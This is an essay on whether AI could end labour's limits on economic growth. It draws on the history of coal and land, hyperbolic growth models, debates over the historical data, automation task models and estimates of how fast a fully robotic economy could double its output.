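Other economic historians think Britain could have managed without coal. Gregory Clark and David Jacks estimated that importing Baltic timber instead would have cost at most 4 percent of GDP even in the 1860s, though they conceded that Baltic forests would have come under strain by then. Joel Mokyr argued that inventors without coal would have worked on alternatives, such as better water power. If they are right, coal was less essential, but land was still a limit. Baltic timber would have relieved British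 land by using someone else's, much as food from the Americas did. Britain had several ways around its shortage of land, and coal was the one that could expand most before reaching its own limit.

### The argument from land to labour

The argument that AI could do to labour what coal and steam did to land has three premises:

1. Labour is the limiting factor in today's economy.
2. AI capital, meaning chips, software and robots, can replace labour in most of its uses.
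3. Firms can build and run that capital with little labour.

If all of them are true, output could grow without more workers, as British output grew without more land. How fast it would grow depends on how quickly the machines can multiply.

There is good evidence that labour limits output. Workers received 52.8 percent of the output of US nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If that share measures labour's weight in production, doubling every input except labour would raise output by 39 percent. Doubling every input except land in pre-industrial England would have raised output by 38 percent, so the modern economy depends on labour about as heavily as that economy depended on land. Immigration and later retirement can add workers, but not nearly as fast as investment can add machines.

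Labour is hard to replace with the machines in use so far. Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at one or less. Land was hard to replace too: Bouscasse and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.66 between land and labour, which means that adding workers was a poor substitute for more land. Economies escaped the limits of land through a new technique, which no one could have foreseen from older data on land and labour. A low elasticity today therefore does not rule out a similar escape from the limits of labour, although it gives no reason to expect one.

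Whether AI can replace labour in most of its uses is much less certain. Land supplied food, fodder, fibre, timber and fuel. Coal replaced it mainly as a source of energy, yet this cut land's weight in production by almost half, so AI might have a large effect without replacing every kind of work. But labour has far more uses than land had. Nurses, electricians, teachers and judges do very different things, and no single input underlies their work as energy underlay so much of what land provided. Software can take over only the part done on a screen, and the rest needs robots or people. Demand may also shift towards the work that remains. For example, as people get richer they spend more on health care, which employs a great many people.

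If machines were already replacing labour on a large scale, labour's share of income should be falling. In the official US series, it has fallen since early 2000. Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, reports a broader Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

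In the official series, labour's share fell by about a sixth in 26 years, and only part of that fall came in the 2020s. Land lost almost half of its weight over roughly a century, so the yearly pace was similar. The fall in labour's share does not establish that economies are escaping the limits of labour. It began some twenty years before language models came into wide use, so AI cannot explain the earlier part. Higher profit margins can also lower the labour share without any machine replacing a worker.

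A steady labour share would not show that replacement is far off. In Hansen and Prescott's model, output shows no sign of the coming switch to factories until they become profitable. A firm faces a similar threshold when it compares the cost of a machine with the wage of the worker it would replace. If the machine costs four times the wage and its cost halves every year, the firm keeps the worker for two years and then has a reason to switch. Higher wages bring that date forward. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that machines such as the spinning jenny were invented in Britain because labour there was expensive and coal was cheap, which made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour.

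The premise that AI capital needs little labour is the hardest to judge, because almost no one has measured how much it needs. Coal met the equivalent condition for land, since a mine takes up very little land for the energy it yields. Mining did need many workers, and more than 7 percent of working-age men in the United Kingdom were coal miners in 1900, according to Economics Observatory. That did little to stop coal from easing the limits of land, because labour was not the scarce input. If AI capital needed as much labour as coal did, it would do far less to ease a limit on labour, since every expansion would use more of the input it was supposed to replace.

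An AI company's payroll covers only part of the labour its services need, because its suppliers employ people too. Suppose the company spends 10 percent of its revenue on staff and 70 percent on chips, buildings and electricity. If wages throughout the supply chain make up half the cost of those purchases, labour accounts for 45 percent of the revenue. A proper estimate would have to include the labour used in chip design, chip factories, the making of their equipment, data centre construction and power stations.

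Even that estimate could be misleading, because when chips are scarce, their makers earn high profits, and wages become a smaller share of the price even though each chip takes as many hours of work as before. Counting the hours of work behind a given amount of computing every few years would show more directly whether AI capital is becoming less dependent on labour.

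## Whether past accelerations are evidence for another one

An English observer in 1700, looking back over four centuries, would have had little reason to expect output per person to grow by 1 percent a year, and would have been wrong about the next two centuries. Some writers on AI conclude from this that, since growth has sped up roughly tenfold before, nobody should dismiss another tenfold rise, to 20 or 30 percent a year, just because no one alive has seen such growth.

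The argument that past accelerations are evidence for another one has two versions. In the first, growth has been accelerating for thousands of years, and the Industrial Revolution was part of that continuous trend, which can in principle be extrapolated into the future. In the second, growth stayed at roughly the same slow rate for long periods and then jumped, once with farming and once with industry. Two jumps are weak evidence about when a third would come or how large it would be.

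### More people, more ideas

The best-known model of continuous acceleration comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It depends on ideas being what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Any number of farmers can use the same design for a plough, for example, although two farmers cannot use the same plough at the same time. If the population doubles and each person is as inventive as before, twice as many ideas appear each year, and everyone can use all of them.

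Kremer added this to the Malthusian economy of the previous section, in which the population grows at about g/α when productivity grows at a rate g, where α is land's weight in production. Kremer then assumed that productivity grows in proportion to the number of people, L, so that g = c × L, where c stands for each person's inventiveness. It follows that

growth rate of L = (c/α) × L

Multiplying both sides by L gives the speed at which the population rises:

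dL/dt = (c/α) × L²

Apart from the constant, this is the equation for accelerating growth from the first section, with e equal to one. Its solution is

L(t) = L₀ / (1 − r × t)

where L₀ is the population at the start and r its growth rate at the start. The curve is a hyperbola, so economists call this hyperbolic growth. After 1/r years the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and the population becomes infinite. If the population starts by growing at 0.05 percent a year, that happens after 2,000 years. Since income per person stays the same, total output follows the same path.

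Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. If the model is right, population should grow faster when it is larger, and until about the 1960s it did. Each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate about half a percentage point higher, and population size alone accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in growth rates.

He also compared regions that lost contact when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. His model predicts that the larger regions had more ideas and therefore supported more people per square kilometre by 1500. Europe, Asia and Africa together had about 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03, which matches the predicted order. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Australia and Tasmania, died out. This test doesn't depend on guesses about world population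 in 5000 BC, so it is less vulnerable to bad data than the long series. But Europe and Asia also had more plants and animals suited to farming, and a comparison of so few regions cannot separate that advantage from the effect of size.

### Roodman's random process

Plagues and wars keep real economies from following a smooth curve. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, allowed for this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, the expected growth of world output depends on how large output already is, much as in Kremer's. Random shocks also push output up or down, and later growth starts from the new level, so a plague sets back the whole later path.

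Davidson explains in a blog post for Open Philanthropy that Roodman calibrated the model to data for the last 12,000 years. The model produces a range of possible futures, and in the median one, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman takes this date as a sign that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run rather than the steady growth rich countries are used to, though he does not expect output to become infinite. When he adds natural resources that production can use up, the economy can collapse as well as explode. He thinks that AI would be the most plausible cause of an explosion, and that the explosion could be very large without being infinite.

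Projected singularity dates depend heavily on which centuries of data are used. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extends a simpler accelerating curve from several periods. Growth between about 0 and 500 CE points to a singularity between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 to one around 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 to one in the later 20th century. Two of those dates have already passed. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and got a singularity on Friday, November 13, 2026. On that day the world had a little over 8 billion people, and the population was growing by less than 1 percent a year.

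### Why the feedback stopped

The curves failed in the 20th century because people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Kremer's feedback depends on three links: more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy dates the break in the second link to around 1880. Births in the leading economies then fell as incomes rose, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. It still paid for extra machines, but machines and technology together were not enough to keep growth accelerating.

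In the full version of Kremer's model, population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with it in rich ones, so the model allows for a slowdown as the world gets richer. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has more than halved since.

Growth in output per person stayed near 2 percent after the break, even though the feedback had ended. Davidson thinks the most likely explanation, at about 75 percent probability, is that new ideas became harder to find but the number of researchers kept growing fast enough to make up for it. If so, growth should slow as the world's population, and therefore the supply of new researchers, levels off. Davidson therefore also considers stagnation this century highly plausible.

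This affects how much confidence to place in Roodman's date of 2047. The version of his model that produces the date includes only output and chance. Because it leaves out births, the disappointing growth of recent decades can only count as bad luck, after which output should return to an accelerating path. If falling births are the real reason for the slow growth, output won't return to that path unless something else, such as AI, does what extra people used to do.

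The same explanation weakens the case for expecting 2 percent growth to last. On this account, the steady growth of the past 150 years depended on a growing supply of researchers, and a change in how fast that supply grows could speed up economic growth or slow it down.

### Growth in separate modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, modelled the same history differently in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He fitted a model to world output over the last two million years in which three ways of living, or modes, each grow at their own constant rate. A new mode grows faster than the earlier ones but starts out tiny, so its growth hardly shows in the total at first. Once it makes up a large part of the economy, overall growth rises towards the new mode's rate.

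| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times faster |

Hanson's model gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, which looks too fast, since world output has doubled only every 20 to 30 years since 1900. In the model, however, 6.3 years is the pace industry would reach on its own, and the present economy is still a mixture of industry and farming.

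Hanson estimated the next mode's doubling time by supposing that it would speed growth up by about as much as the last two did. A mode 140 times faster than industry would double output every 16 days, and one 250 times faster every 9 days. In a passage Karnofsky quotes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Hanson concludes that the world could see "a doubling time of roughly two weeks or less" within the next century. He makes this conditional on growth coming in exponential modes and on a new transition resembling the old ones.

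Doubling every two weeks would multiply output by about 67 million in a year. Building a power station or a chip factory takes far longer than two weeks, so the pattern seems unlikely to hold so exactly. Hanson also considers a "slow" next mode with a doubling time of two years, or about 41 percent growth a year, which is still explosive. Even if that mode lasted for twenty doublings, more than in any earlier mode, it would end after forty years, with output about a million times larger than at the start.

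The inference rests on two transitions, and the first left no economic records. Karnofsky accepts that there are no strong reasons for growth modes to follow any particular pattern, and calls Hanson's projection a reasonable best guess if they do. He cares more about a weaker claim, that if growth has moved to a much faster mode twice, a third move is possible and people who predict one should not face an unusually high burden of proof. He thinks this claim holds whether growth accelerated continuously or moved through separate modes, though he finds it somewhat less solid in the second case. The weaker claim is much easier to accept than Hanson's two-week doubling time, but it leaves open both the date and the size of the next change.

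### How much of the early record is real

The long curve depends on data from before the Industrial Revolution, which are very poor. As far as Ben Garfinkel could tell in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Kremer's population figures for the years between 10,000 BC and 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also tried archaeological data that economists had not used before. The better-founded series did not show growth rising in proportion to the size of the economy, and if anything they pointed slightly the other way.

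Garfinkel doubts the model as well as the data. It may no longer produce hyperbolic growth when one of its main parameters is updated with more recent figures, and he thinks it exaggerates how much invention contributed to the growth of farming societies. He is confident that growth accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well, and it gives much less reason to expect another acceleration.

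Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the comments on Garfinkel's essay. He accepted the main point about the data, including that a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for the year 1 would be enough to remove the apparent acceleration before 1500. Kremer's figures put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth rises from about 0.04 percent a year in the first period to about 0.06 percent in the second. If the population in the year 1 was 255 million, growth instead falls slightly, from about 0.04 percent to 0.03 percent.

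But Christiano did not think losing these data should change anyone's mind much. He estimated that the years between 10,000 BC and 1500 supply about a third of the evidence that could distinguish continuous acceleration from a series of jumps. The best data begin around 1500 and show growth speeding up gradually over centuries, which a model with one sudden jump fits badly. A series of separate modes also has more adjustable parameters than a single accelerating curve, so it should fit better anyway, which makes a good fit weaker evidence for it.

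He also questioned why anyone would favour jumps. The idea that farming and industry were sharp breaks comes largely from traditional histories, which rest on the same sort of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population figures. Garfinkel called this a fair point. He admitted that he leans towards jumps because historians tend to describe history that way, and that their evidence is also weak. Of the alternatives to continuous acceleration, he finds it most likely that growth before industry was messy, with a rough upper limit in each era.

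Another comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* gives a test that applies to both sides. Any curve can match the past if its differences from the data count as random error, so the errors need checking. Suppose a curve predicts that population stops growing after 1950, but population keeps rising. The errors after 1950 then all point the same way, which random errors would hardly ever do, so the curve is probably wrong. Continuous acceleration has this problem in the 20th century, when growth kept falling short of its predictions. Christiano concedes that both the slow growth before 1500 and the recent slowdown are unlikely in Roodman's model.

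The British figures support Christiano on one point, since growth in Britain rose in steps over about two centuries, and newer estimates show a smoother rise. But a one-off transition can also be gradual, and evidence from one country between 1600 and 1850 cannot show whether world growth was already accelerating in Roman times. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the long-run trend, but calls the analysis very crude, and the early part of that trend depends on the kind of data Garfinkel criticises. His objection therefore seriously weakens projections such as 2047, but has less force against the simpler observation that growth once rose a great deal and stayed high.

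### Tenfold compared with what

Even that observation may not support a tenfold rise today. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, begins with British output per person, which grew by about 0.07 percent a year between 1252 and 1652 and by about 1.02 percent between 1850 and 1913, roughly fifteen times as fast. But 0.07 percent is so close to zero that years with ten times that growth, 0.7 percent, were fairly common before the Industrial Revolution, and a good harvest could produce one. Ten times today's average would be about 20 percent, and years with that much growth are much rarer now than 0.7 percent years were then.

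Clancy therefore measures the acceleration in standard deviations. The standard deviation of growth is roughly how far growth in a typical year falls from its average. The method divides the rise in growth during the Industrial Revolution by the standard deviation at the time, and then adds the same number of today's standard deviations to today's growth rate:

new growth rate = today's rate + (1.02 − 0.07) × (standard deviation today / standard deviation then)

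Suppose that the standard deviation of growth was 5 percentage points before the Industrial Revolution and 4 points in the modern period, which are illustrative round numbers rather than Clancy's. The rise of 0.95 points was then about a fifth of a standard deviation, and a rise of the same relative size today would be about 0.8 points. That would take growth from 2 percent a year to about 2.8 percent, which is also Clancy's result for the leading economies. This would be a large improvement by modern standards, but still far below 20 percent.

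If errors in the medieval figures make growth before 1652 look more erratic than it was, the calculation understates how big a break the Industrial Revolution was. But halving the earlier standard deviation in the example raises the answer only to about 3.5 percent. To reach 20 percent, growth would have to vary about nineteen times as much from year to year now as it did before 1652, which better data are very unlikely to show.

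A more serious doubt is whether yearly variation is the right unit. In a farming economy it mostly reflects the weather, and there is no obvious reason why a new technology's effect should be proportional to the weather's. People in 1650 had also seen many years of 1 percent growth, but never a century of them. Over a century, growth of 0.07 percent a year raises output per person by 7 percent, while growth of 1.02 percent nearly triples it. The calculation is therefore a good answer to the claim that a tenfold rise would be nothing new, but it does not show a limit to what a different technology could do. Clancy does not seem to think explosive growth is impossible either. In an earlier debate with the economist Tamay Besiroglu, Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, he put the chance at 10 to 20 percent once AI has spread through the economy, with most of that probability at the low end of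 the explosive range. Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent.

Multiples are also unreliable because the starting rate is tiny and nobody knows it well. The table sets several estimates side by side.

| Estimate | Earlier rate (% a year) | Later rate (% a year) | Multiple | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadberry, British output per person, 1270s–1700 to 1800–1850 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 4 | 0.6 |
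| Clancy, British output per person, 1252–1652 to 1850–1913 | 0.07 | 1.02 | 15 | 1.0 |
| Davidson, world output, over a few hundred years | 0.3 | 3 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Halperin, output per person, before 1750 to today | 0.01 | 2 | 200 | 2.0 |

In estimates of past accelerations, the growth rate rose to between 4 and 200 times its earlier level, but always by less than 3 percentage points. The range of multiples is wide partly because the estimates cover different places and periods. Explosive growth of 30 percent would add about 27 points to the growth of world output. No past acceleration came close to that in percentage points, though several may have matched it as a multiple. Neither measure is obviously the right one, since the choice depends on what makes growth change. Multiples suit Kremer's model because its growth rate rises in proportion to population.

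### Ten thousand years or 150

Halperin plots how long world output has taken to double over the last million years, from about 100,000 years at the start to about 35 now. Halperin thinks expectations about future growth depend on which part of this record one trusts more. Someone who trusts the last 150 years more would expect output per person to grow 2 percent a year, while someone who trusts the longer record more would expect growth to speed up again.

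Davidson gives some weight to both the recent and the long-run growth records. For the next few years he relies mainly on the recent record because its data are newer and better. He gives the long record more weight in forecasts further ahead, since it covers more time and includes large changes in growth. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Davidson does not think anyone should simply extrapolate this pattern, which would bring 30 percent growth within decades. Without a better understanding of what caused the earlier increases, he would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it.

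Most economists who have made long-range forecasts rely on the recent record. In the expert survey that Davidson considers the most thorough, every respondent thought it 90 percent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1 percent. Davidson points out that the survey provided growth figures only for the 20th century and included nothing about explosive growth, and that respondents rated their own expertise on the question at 6 out of 10. Their answers are better evidence of what economists expect when they start from the last hundred years than of how they would judge a machine that could do the work of the additional people Kremer's feedback requires.

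Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, based more on the possibility that AI could do the work of inventors than on any trend line. If growth accelerated for thousands of years because more output led to more inventors, and stopped accelerating when it no longer did, then the length of either period matters less than whether more output can again lead to more inventors, this time AI systems.

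## What happens to growth when machines can do all production work

The feedback in Kremer's model depended on more people having more ideas, but machines could produce a similar feedback without any new ideas. If machines did all the work of making goods, including more machines, the economy could invest part of its output in machines that would produce more output. The simplest way to study this is to hold technology fixed and ask how much growth investment alone can produce.

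### Why growth from investment fades

The standard model of investment is the one that the American economist Robert Solow published in 1956. It has the same form as the factory equation in Hansen and Prescott's model:

Y = A × K^θ × L^(1−θ)

Y is output, K capital, L labour, A technology and θ capital's share of income, about 40 percent. Each year the economy saves and invests a fraction s of its output, while a fraction d of its capital wears out:

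dK/dt = s × Y − d × K

Dividing both sides by K gives

growth rate of capital = s/v − d

where v is K/Y, the capital that the economy needs for each unit of yearly output. Suppose that people save 30 percent of output, that 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and that v is 3. Capital then grows by 5 percent a year and total output by 2 percent, which is 40 percent of 5. Output grows more slowly than capital because the number of workers stays the same, so each new machine has fewer people to run it, and v rises. Once v reaches 6, all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines and growth stops, with output 59 percent above its starting level. A higher saving rate would raise the final level, but growth would still fade unless technology improved.

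### Automating one task after another

Solow's equation treats all work as a single input, so it cannot represent a machine that takes over part of the work. In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira proposed a task model, in which output comes from many separate tasks. People do each task until it is automated, and then a machine can do it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) builds on Zeira's model and treats AI as the latest form of an automation process that began more than 200 years ago.

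Combining the tasks in Zeira's model gives Solow's equation again, except that θ now measures the importance of the tasks that machines do. Automation therefore raises θ, which weakens diminishing returns to capital because new machines depend less on a fixed number of workers. In the second column of the table, technology (A) is fixed, the saving and depreciation rates are those from the example above, and v starts at 3. In the third column, A grows by 1.2 percent a year.

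| Weight of automated tasks (θ) | Total output when growth from investment stops (start = 1) | Long-run yearly growth of output per person with improving technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 percent |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 3 percent |
| 0.8 | 16 | 6 percent |
| 0.95 | about 500,000 | 24 percent |

The third column comes from Aghion and colleagues' formula for long-run growth, g/(1−θ), where g is the growth rate of A. Growth is faster than g because better technology raises output, and investing part of the extra output raises it again.

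If the economy worked this way, growth and capital's share of income should have risen throughout two centuries of automation, but both were roughly constant for most of the 20th century. Aghion and colleagues explain this by assuming that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution below one. The tasks people still do then limit total output, and spending shifts towards them and away from automated tasks, much as it shifted away from food when food became plentiful.

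Trammell and Korinek work through this version in the 2025 revision of their survey. With an elasticity of one half and enough capital for the automated tasks, automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year makes output grow 2 percent a year. Whenever the number of human tasks halves, twice as many workers are available for each one. After 200 years machines do 87 percent of all tasks, but growth can still be 2 percent and workers can receive a large share of income. Steady growth in the past is therefore compatible with a sharp change once no human task remains to hold back output.

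The change could also come before machines can do everything. Suppose machines could do 90 percent of tasks, and one machine does the work of one person. The economy then needs nine machines for every worker before machines can do all of those tasks. With fewer, people still do some tasks that machines could do, so an extra machine adds as much output as an extra worker. Trammell and Korinek find that if investment never catches up with automation in this way, growth proceeds as it would under full automation.

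### When machines can make more machines

Under full automation, twice as many machines produce twice as much output, because no shortage of workers gets in the way. Capital no longer runs into diminishing returns, so v stays constant and output grows at the same rate as capital:

growth rate of output = s/v − d

With a saving rate of 30 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, growth is 5 percent a year if v is 3, and it no longer fades. Output then doubles every 14 years. If v is 1, growth is 25 percent and output doubles about every three years. So full automation does not guarantee explosive growth. Growth depends on how much machinery it takes to build more machines, including the robots and chips that replace workers, and on how long the machines last. If 20 percent of the capital wore out each year, as might happen in an economy full of computer chips, growth would be 10 percent with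 a v of 1, and the economy would shrink with a v of 3.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would "dramatically raise the growth rate" in almost any standard model. This holds even if machines are imperfect replacements for people, as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above one, saving isn't negligible, and machines can copy themselves reasonably fast. If technology also keeps improving, growth accelerates without limit but never reaches a singularity. In the example with a v of 1, a technology that halved v would lift growth from 25 to 55 percent a year.

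Output can become infinite at a finite date, a singularity, if production also generates a lasting input. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models firms that automate tasks using data they collect as they produce. The data have diminishing returns but never wear out. With either data or capital alone, growth stays finite, but together they produce a singularity. The model needs no separate research sector, but it relaxes the assumption of fixed technology, since more data let machines do more.

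Saving could fall as people become richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that it cannot fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating, given improving technology and the usual assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption. Income may also shift towards people who save more, since those who live mainly off capital currently save a larger share of their income than those who live off wages.

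In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) study the years before machines can do all production work, when workers' savings still pay for some of the investment. Rapid automation could cut workers' income and, with it, the savings that help fund further automation. They define "breakaway" as the stage when savings from machine income alone can pay for further automation. In their model, a shift of income to the owners of machines can help the economy stay in breakaway even when the latest automation slightly lowers output.

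Growth also depends on which goods machines can make. If machines were good at building other machines but poor at replacing people in consumer services, they would multiply quickly while a shortage of labour continued to limit consumption. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of exactly one in consumer goods, consumption would grow, but more slowly than the number of machines. If the capital stock grew by 25 percent a year and capital's weight in consumer goods was 0.4, consumption would grow by 10 percent a year.

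Full automation might not require a sudden breakthrough. Suppose a machine that can replace a worker exists but is very expensive. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, with capital earning 40 percent of income, firms start building such machines once equipment per worker exceeds two-thirds of a machine's price. A $900,000 robot would become worthwhile at $600,000 of equipment per worker. Ordinary growth keeps raising equipment per worker, so the economy eventually crosses the threshold, much as the factories in Hansen and Prescott's model eventually became profitable. This argument holds only if machines that can do all human work can be built at some fixed cost.

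Economic data show little sign of this change so far. Trammell and Korinek report that, in data up to 2025, growth was not speeding up and information technology was not rapidly taking over the capital stock. The supply chains for robots and computers also showed little sign of self-sustaining growth. But the switch can be abrupt in these models, so it could still be close.

### How fast robots and factories could double

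In the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates how fast the US economy could grow if robots and computers replaced all workers. He uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all industries could grow together, assuming that production methods otherwise stay the same and that the economy reinvests everything it makes.

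With free robots and machines used as much as they are now, output doubles every 14 months. In the growth equation, with s equal to one and d at 5 percent, this implies a v of about 1.5. v is low partly because this economy concentrates on the industries that help it expand. Machinery makes up 17 percent of its output, compared with 1 percent of US output today, and construction makes up 20 percent, compared with 5 percent. With the same v, a saving rate of 30 percent would give growth of only 15 percent a year. Much of the speed therefore comes from reinvesting nearly everything.

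The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds more realistic assumptions, each on top of the ones before.

| Assumption added | Machines used as now | Machines running day and night, with stops for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Free robots and computing | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost | 15 months | 11 months |
| Higher mining and energy costs | 16 months | 12 months |
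| Delays in delivery and construction | 18 months | 14 months |
| Part of output goes to consumption | 36 months | 26 months |

The last row still amounts to growth of about 26 to 38 percent a year, which is around or above the usual threshold for explosive growth. The comparison is loose, however, because *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) measures physical output rather than GDP. Machine-made goods would become so cheap that today's prices would be a poor guide to their value, and measured GDP could grow more slowly.

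Binder assumes that robots are cheap, so they add little to the doubling time. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, output would double in about 25 months instead of 15. Nobody yet sells a robot that can do everything a worker can, so its price is a guess. The estimate of the computing needed to replace a worker is even less certain, with a plausible range that covers a factor of ten thousand. In a reply to a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, but expects costs to fall fast enough to make the slowdown temporary.

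Today's economy could not grow at these rates immediately, because it makes too few of the machines that make other machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level. He tracks energy production, the slowest to expand of the industries that growth depends on. If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If it saves 30 percent and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

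After that, growth could be faster than in the table, since firms would choose methods that suit cheap robot labour. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, assuming only methods that exist or once existed. For example, a steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but tied up less capital per ton of steel. The modern mill is the better choice when labour is expensive, but with cheap robots the older kind would let the economy grow faster because each mill takes less output to build.

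Binder finds that yearly doubling is in line with earlier estimates, including the one in *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought. All of these estimates assume full automation, so their agreement is little evidence about whether it will happen. Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that it won't. That is mostly fair, but a forecaster could expect full automation and still predict slow growth if they thought owners would consume most of the output or governments would restrict factory building.

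One reader similarly asked who would buy a new car every other day. Another answered that growth does not need consumers if governments or companies want more factories for their own purposes, such as an arms race. Binder adds that competition would encourage saving. If two countries start out equal and could each double their output in about ten months, the one that reinvests everything will produce twice as much after two years as the one that reinvests half. This makes high saving plausible among rivals, but input-output tables cannot test that prediction because it is about politics.

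### Construction time, minerals, energy and land

Factories usually take one to two years to build, and the capital tied up in them produces nothing in the meantime. Leaving out depreciation, a delay of τ years changes the growth equation to

growth rate = (s/v) × e^(−growth rate × τ)

because the machines that start work today come from investment made τ years ago, when the economy was smaller. If s and v both equal one, output doubles every 8 months without a delay and every 15 months with a delay of one year. Suppose that machines then become ten times cheaper to build, so that v falls to 0.1. Without the delay, output would double in less than a month. With it, doubling still takes about five months. Construction time therefore hardly matters at today's growth rates but becomes a serious limit on very fast growth.

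In Binder's full model, a two-year delay for buildings lengthens the doubling time from 11 to 17 months. He thinks robot crews could keep the average delay to two or three months, since Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days and most materials arrive well after construction starts. Advanced chip factories may be harder to speed up. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that they could be the main bottleneck, and Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital the economy needs. But a small industry can still be slow to expand, and he said he hadn't investigated the question in detail.

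Minerals seem less of a problem at first, since mining is only about 1 percent of output and iron and aluminium are plentiful, but copper is scarcer. The average ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy ten times larger would have to mine ore with about 0.15 percent. Below roughly 0.1 percent, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract it may rise by a factor of 100 to 1,000. An economy that doubles every year would grow tenfold, and so approach this threshold, in little more than three years. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though the wires and motors are somewhat bulkier, so a shortage of copper is more likely to raise costs than to stop growth.

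Oil would run short even sooner, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate. Binder estimates that with machines running day and night, switching from fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 17 with nuclear power or 18 with solar. The solar figure assumes batteries that store four hours of electricity. A reader objected that this was not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the doubling time with solar power would probably be longer than 18 months.

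Land and other natural resources could limit growth even if machines did all the work. Their share of income is currently below 5 percent. If it stayed at 5 percent, the economy would behave like the last row of the table for Zeira's model, with natural resources in place of labour. If technology did not improve, growth would eventually stop, though only after an enormous rise in output. If technology improved by 1.2 percent a year, total output could keep growing by 24 percent a year.

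The share might not stay so low. If machines are poor substitutes for natural resources, the share rises as machines multiply, and output eventually stalls. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because the world uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But solar panels on all the world's land would supply only about 6,000 terawatts, some 330 times present energy use, according to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy that doubled every year would need that much in less than nine years, and one growing by 25 percent a year would need it in about 26.

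## What happens to growth when machines do research

The self-copying factories of the previous section used roughly today's designs. Better designs would let them get more output from the same copper, land and sunlight, so an automated economy's growth also depends on how fast research improves technology. If machines also did the research, investment could produce researchers just as it produces robots.

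### Why steady progress needs more researchers

Kremer's model assumed that twice as many people would make productivity grow twice as fast, however advanced technology already was. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a more cautious equation for producing ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−b)

A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is one half, for example, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress in a year. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives

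growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^b

With a fixed number of researchers, the bottom of the fraction rises and progress slows down. To keep progress steady, the number of researchers has to keep growing:

long-run growth rate of A = r × growth rate of L, where r = λ/b

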